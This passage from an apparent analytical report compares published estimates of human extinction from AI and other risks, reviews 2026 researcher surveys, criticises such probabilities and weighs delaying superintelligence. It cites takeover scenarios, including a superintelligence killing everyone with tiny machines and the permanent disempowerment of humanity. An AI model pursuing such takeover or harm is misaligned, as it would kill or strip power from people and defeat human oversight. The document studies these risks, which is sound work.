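| 2008 | Oxford conference participants | Human extinction before 2100 | 5% | 5% from weapons, 0.5% from an accident | 2% | 1% |
| 2015 | Pamlin and Armstrong | Extinction, or collapse without recovery, within 100 years | 0–10% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | No separate figure | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | No separate figure | 0.01% | 0.074% |
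| 2022 | Domain experts | Human extinction by 2100 | 3% | No separate figure | 1% | 0.55% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Ord's figures cover permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, so they should be higher than an extinction estimate from someone who shared his views. The conference attracted people who already worried about such disasters. Pamlin and Armstrong's range for AI is so wide that it mainly reflects their uncertainty.

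Even so, nanotechnology's rank fell sharply after 2008, when nanotechnology weapons shared first place with AI. In 2015 Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate for nanotechnology was a thousandth of the top of their range for AI. Ord included it among "other" human-made dangers, which he put at 1 in 50 altogether, and the tournament had no separate question about it.

One reason is that nobody built an assembler, while AI improved quickly. The Oxford participants already thought weapons were ten times as dangerous as accidents, which fits Phoenix's view.

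Part of the change comes from how forecasters classify the dangers. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a superintelligence kills everyone with tiny machines. Forecasters would now count those deaths under AI, though they once treated nanotechnology as a separate ending.

### Estimates in 2026

AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In its latest survey the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high estimates. Across three wordings of the question, 26 per cent of researchers put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

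AI Impacts published these results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before the Hugging Face attack and the release of most of the models this report discusses. In the 2023 survey the median had been 5 per cent. It may have doubled without much change in opinion, because people tend to give round numbers. In the newer survey 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, so the median would have been below 10 if a few of them had answered 5 instead. For 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.

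In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers different questions from those in earlier surveys. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost four in ten wanted the most advanced systems to be developed more slowly. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but nearly half expected AI's long-term effect to be good.

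In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. These answers are not estimates of the probability of extinction, because a researcher might want a slowdown for other reasons, such as fraud or lost jobs.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, Tom's Hardware reported in September 2026 (*More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

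In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. He said the figure was not precise and reflected how many basic disputes about AI remain unresolved. He expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, and wants a pause now.

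Unresolved disputes are a good reason to avoid a probability near zero or 100 per cent, but they don't by themselves justify 50 per cent. Somebody equally unsure whether people will die, live without power or flourish might give each outcome a third. Irving also bases his estimate on what AI systems may be able to do, what they may want and how people are likely to respond, so a critic would have to examine those judgements.

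Some estimates are higher. Soares puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a news report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70 per cent within three years if there was no government regulation or coordinated slowdown. Christiano's coin-flip estimate is also for a case in which people do nothing to slow AI down.

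The period an estimate covers matters as much as the condition it assumes. Ord and Hubinger both gave a figure of about 10 per cent, but Ord's covers a century and Hubinger's a decade. They average about 0.1 and 1 per cent a year respectively. If the risk is concentrated at the point when a superintelligence is built, neither average applies to any particular year, but the difference still shows how much sooner Hubinger expects the danger.

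The disasters also vary in size. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent if nobody adds safeguards. They defined catastrophic harm as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The damage Amodei feared from a hijacked internet would meet that definition without threatening civilisation.

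### Why so many people say 10 per cent

Hubinger, Nanda and the median researcher probably did not reach 10 per cent independently, which makes their agreement less impressive. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent "seems a not unreasonable estimate". He was echoing what an Anthropic scientist had said the day before, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Hinton added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

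Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question about this risk. The median answer was 10 per cent, and nine in ten models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. AI researchers' answers to the same question in 2023 varied much more, with the middle nine-tenths ranging from 0 to 70 per cent.

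The models' figure very likely came from people. Their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters 18 per cent of the time, and Kauk thinks their answers mostly reflect an average of what humans have written. More expensive models gave higher figures, but price is only a rough guide to ability, and the experiment does not show that the higher figures reflect a better understanding of the danger. A reader who asks a chatbot about extinction may therefore get the impression that researchers agree when they do not.

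### What a survey can measure

The AI Impacts survey analysed 1,580 responses, a large sample, but its organisers had written to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. They think the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also attract people who expect a great deal from the field. It's hard to say whether these biases raise or lower the estimated probability of extinction, since someone impressed by AI might be more hopeful about it or more afraid.

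*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average estimate of 50.5 per cent beforehand, compared with 16.2 per cent among researchers in 2023. The gap may partly reflect a slight difference in wording, because the Harvard question concerned "unimpeded" AI, but it may also reflect an interested audience that had chosen to attend.

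Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that such speculation distracts from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and loss of privacy. That is an argument about priorities, and an extinction risk could be real even if discussing it distracted from other problems. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent of researchers in the newer survey were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 per cent about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

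AI Impacts' *FAQ* disputes the claim that the results depend on one question. Everyone who finished the 2023 survey had to consider outcomes like extinction in two different ways, and the survey used four wordings in all. The median answer was 5 per cent for three of the wordings and 10 per cent for the fourth. The answers are therefore fairly stable, but that doesn't show they are accurate.

The same researchers are much less consistent about dates. In the newer survey, they gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked when machines could take over every occupation, they said 2098. Nobody has fully explained the 56-year gap, and it suggests that the researchers are unlikely to have a precise idea of whether AI will kill them.

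Careless reporting adds to the confusion. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median was a 10 per cent chance that the technology "kills us all". But the question also covered disempowerment, so any researcher who thought people might survive without power must have put the chance of everyone dying lower than their answer.

### Whether anyone can estimate this

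Narayanan and Kapoor made a deeper criticism in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which considered three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past cases, as an insurer does with car crashes, but AI has never caused an extinction and nothing else is similar enough to count. The second is to calculate from known laws, as an astronomer does with an asteroid's path, but there is no such theory of how AI will behave. The third is personal judgement, and they argued that governments should not base policy on it without evidence that the people judging are good at this kind of question.

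Each of the six inputs to Carlsmith's calculation is a judgement, even though the calculation looks like the astronomer's method. Multiplying them makes the reasoning clearer but does not make the inputs more reliable.

Forecasters usually earn trust through a record of past predictions, which is nearly impossible to build for very unlikely events. The two groups in the tournament gave probabilities of 0.38 per cent and 3 per cent. If a hundred comparable events could each be tested, the chance that none happened would be 68 per cent if the lower estimate were right and about 5 per cent if the higher one were. A hundred tests would therefore give a fair idea of which group was right, but extinction allows only one test, and nobody would be left to record it if it happened.

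The tournament's organisers knew this, so they paid participants partly for accurately predicting other people's forecasts. That rewards people for understanding the opposing view, but it can't show which view is correct. After months of discussion, the experts' median for extinction by AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. In a later project, the institute had a small group of sceptics and another of worried people study the question together for weeks. The two groups finished with medians of roughly 0.1 and 20 per cent respectively for an existential catastrophe by 2100, close to where they had started.

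Experts and superforecasters may each be biased. People who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying it, so many experts on a panel may have been worried before they began. Superforecasters have learned that dramatic changes seldom happen by the predicted date, which helps them forecast ordinary politics but could mislead them about something new.

In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated it, the superforecasters more badly. But the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of the risk of extinction, so the short-term results don't show whose estimates to believe.

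Superforecasters have since become less sceptical about AI's progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. If superforecasters still give lower odds of extinction than experts do, it can't be only because they expect slow progress. They may think that capable AI is easier to control than the experts believe, or that people are harder to kill.

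The forecasters' main reply to their critics is that decisions contain estimates even when nobody writes them down. A government that ignores extinction by AI is acting as though the chance were very small. Others can challenge a stated number, and repeated surveys can show whether opinion is moving. The Insider.gr article *Bloomberg* relays the news agency's view that the institute's polls are the best attempt available, even though the best answer to whether AI will kill everyone is that nobody knows.

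### Using an uncertain number

The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute because he did not know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) noted that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure is for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. If the risk were 10 per cent and mathematicians reduced it by a thousandth of its value, the figure would be about 820,000.

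Either number would justify a small institute. But the same multiplication would justify almost any project whose supporters claimed a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, because even a very weak guess gives a large number when multiplied by eight billion lives. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that would help even if the risk from AI turned out to be negligible. RAND's proposals fit this description, so governments can adopt them without settling on a probability.

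A long delay to superintelligence, by contrast, would be a serious mistake if the risk were small. The table applies the earlier formula to three sets of estimates, on the assumptions that the other dangers are spread evenly over time and that a safe superintelligence would end them. The superforecasters put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1 per cent and the experts at 6 per cent, while Ord put existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6.

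| Estimates used | Risk from AI | Other risks over 50 years | Share of the AI risk that a 50-year delay must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.4% | More than all of it |
| Domain experts | 3% | 2% | About two-thirds |
| Ord | 10% | 4% | About a third |

A 50-year delay would not be worth it on the superforecasters' figures, even if it made AI perfectly safe. It would be worth it on Ord's figures if it removed a little over a third of the danger from AI. These results are rough, because group medians don't add up exactly and Ord was estimating a broader kind of disaster. A two-year delay would be much easier to justify. On the experts' figures, the risk from other causes during those two years would be less than 0.1 per cent, so the delay would need to remove only about a thirty-eighth of the risk from AI.
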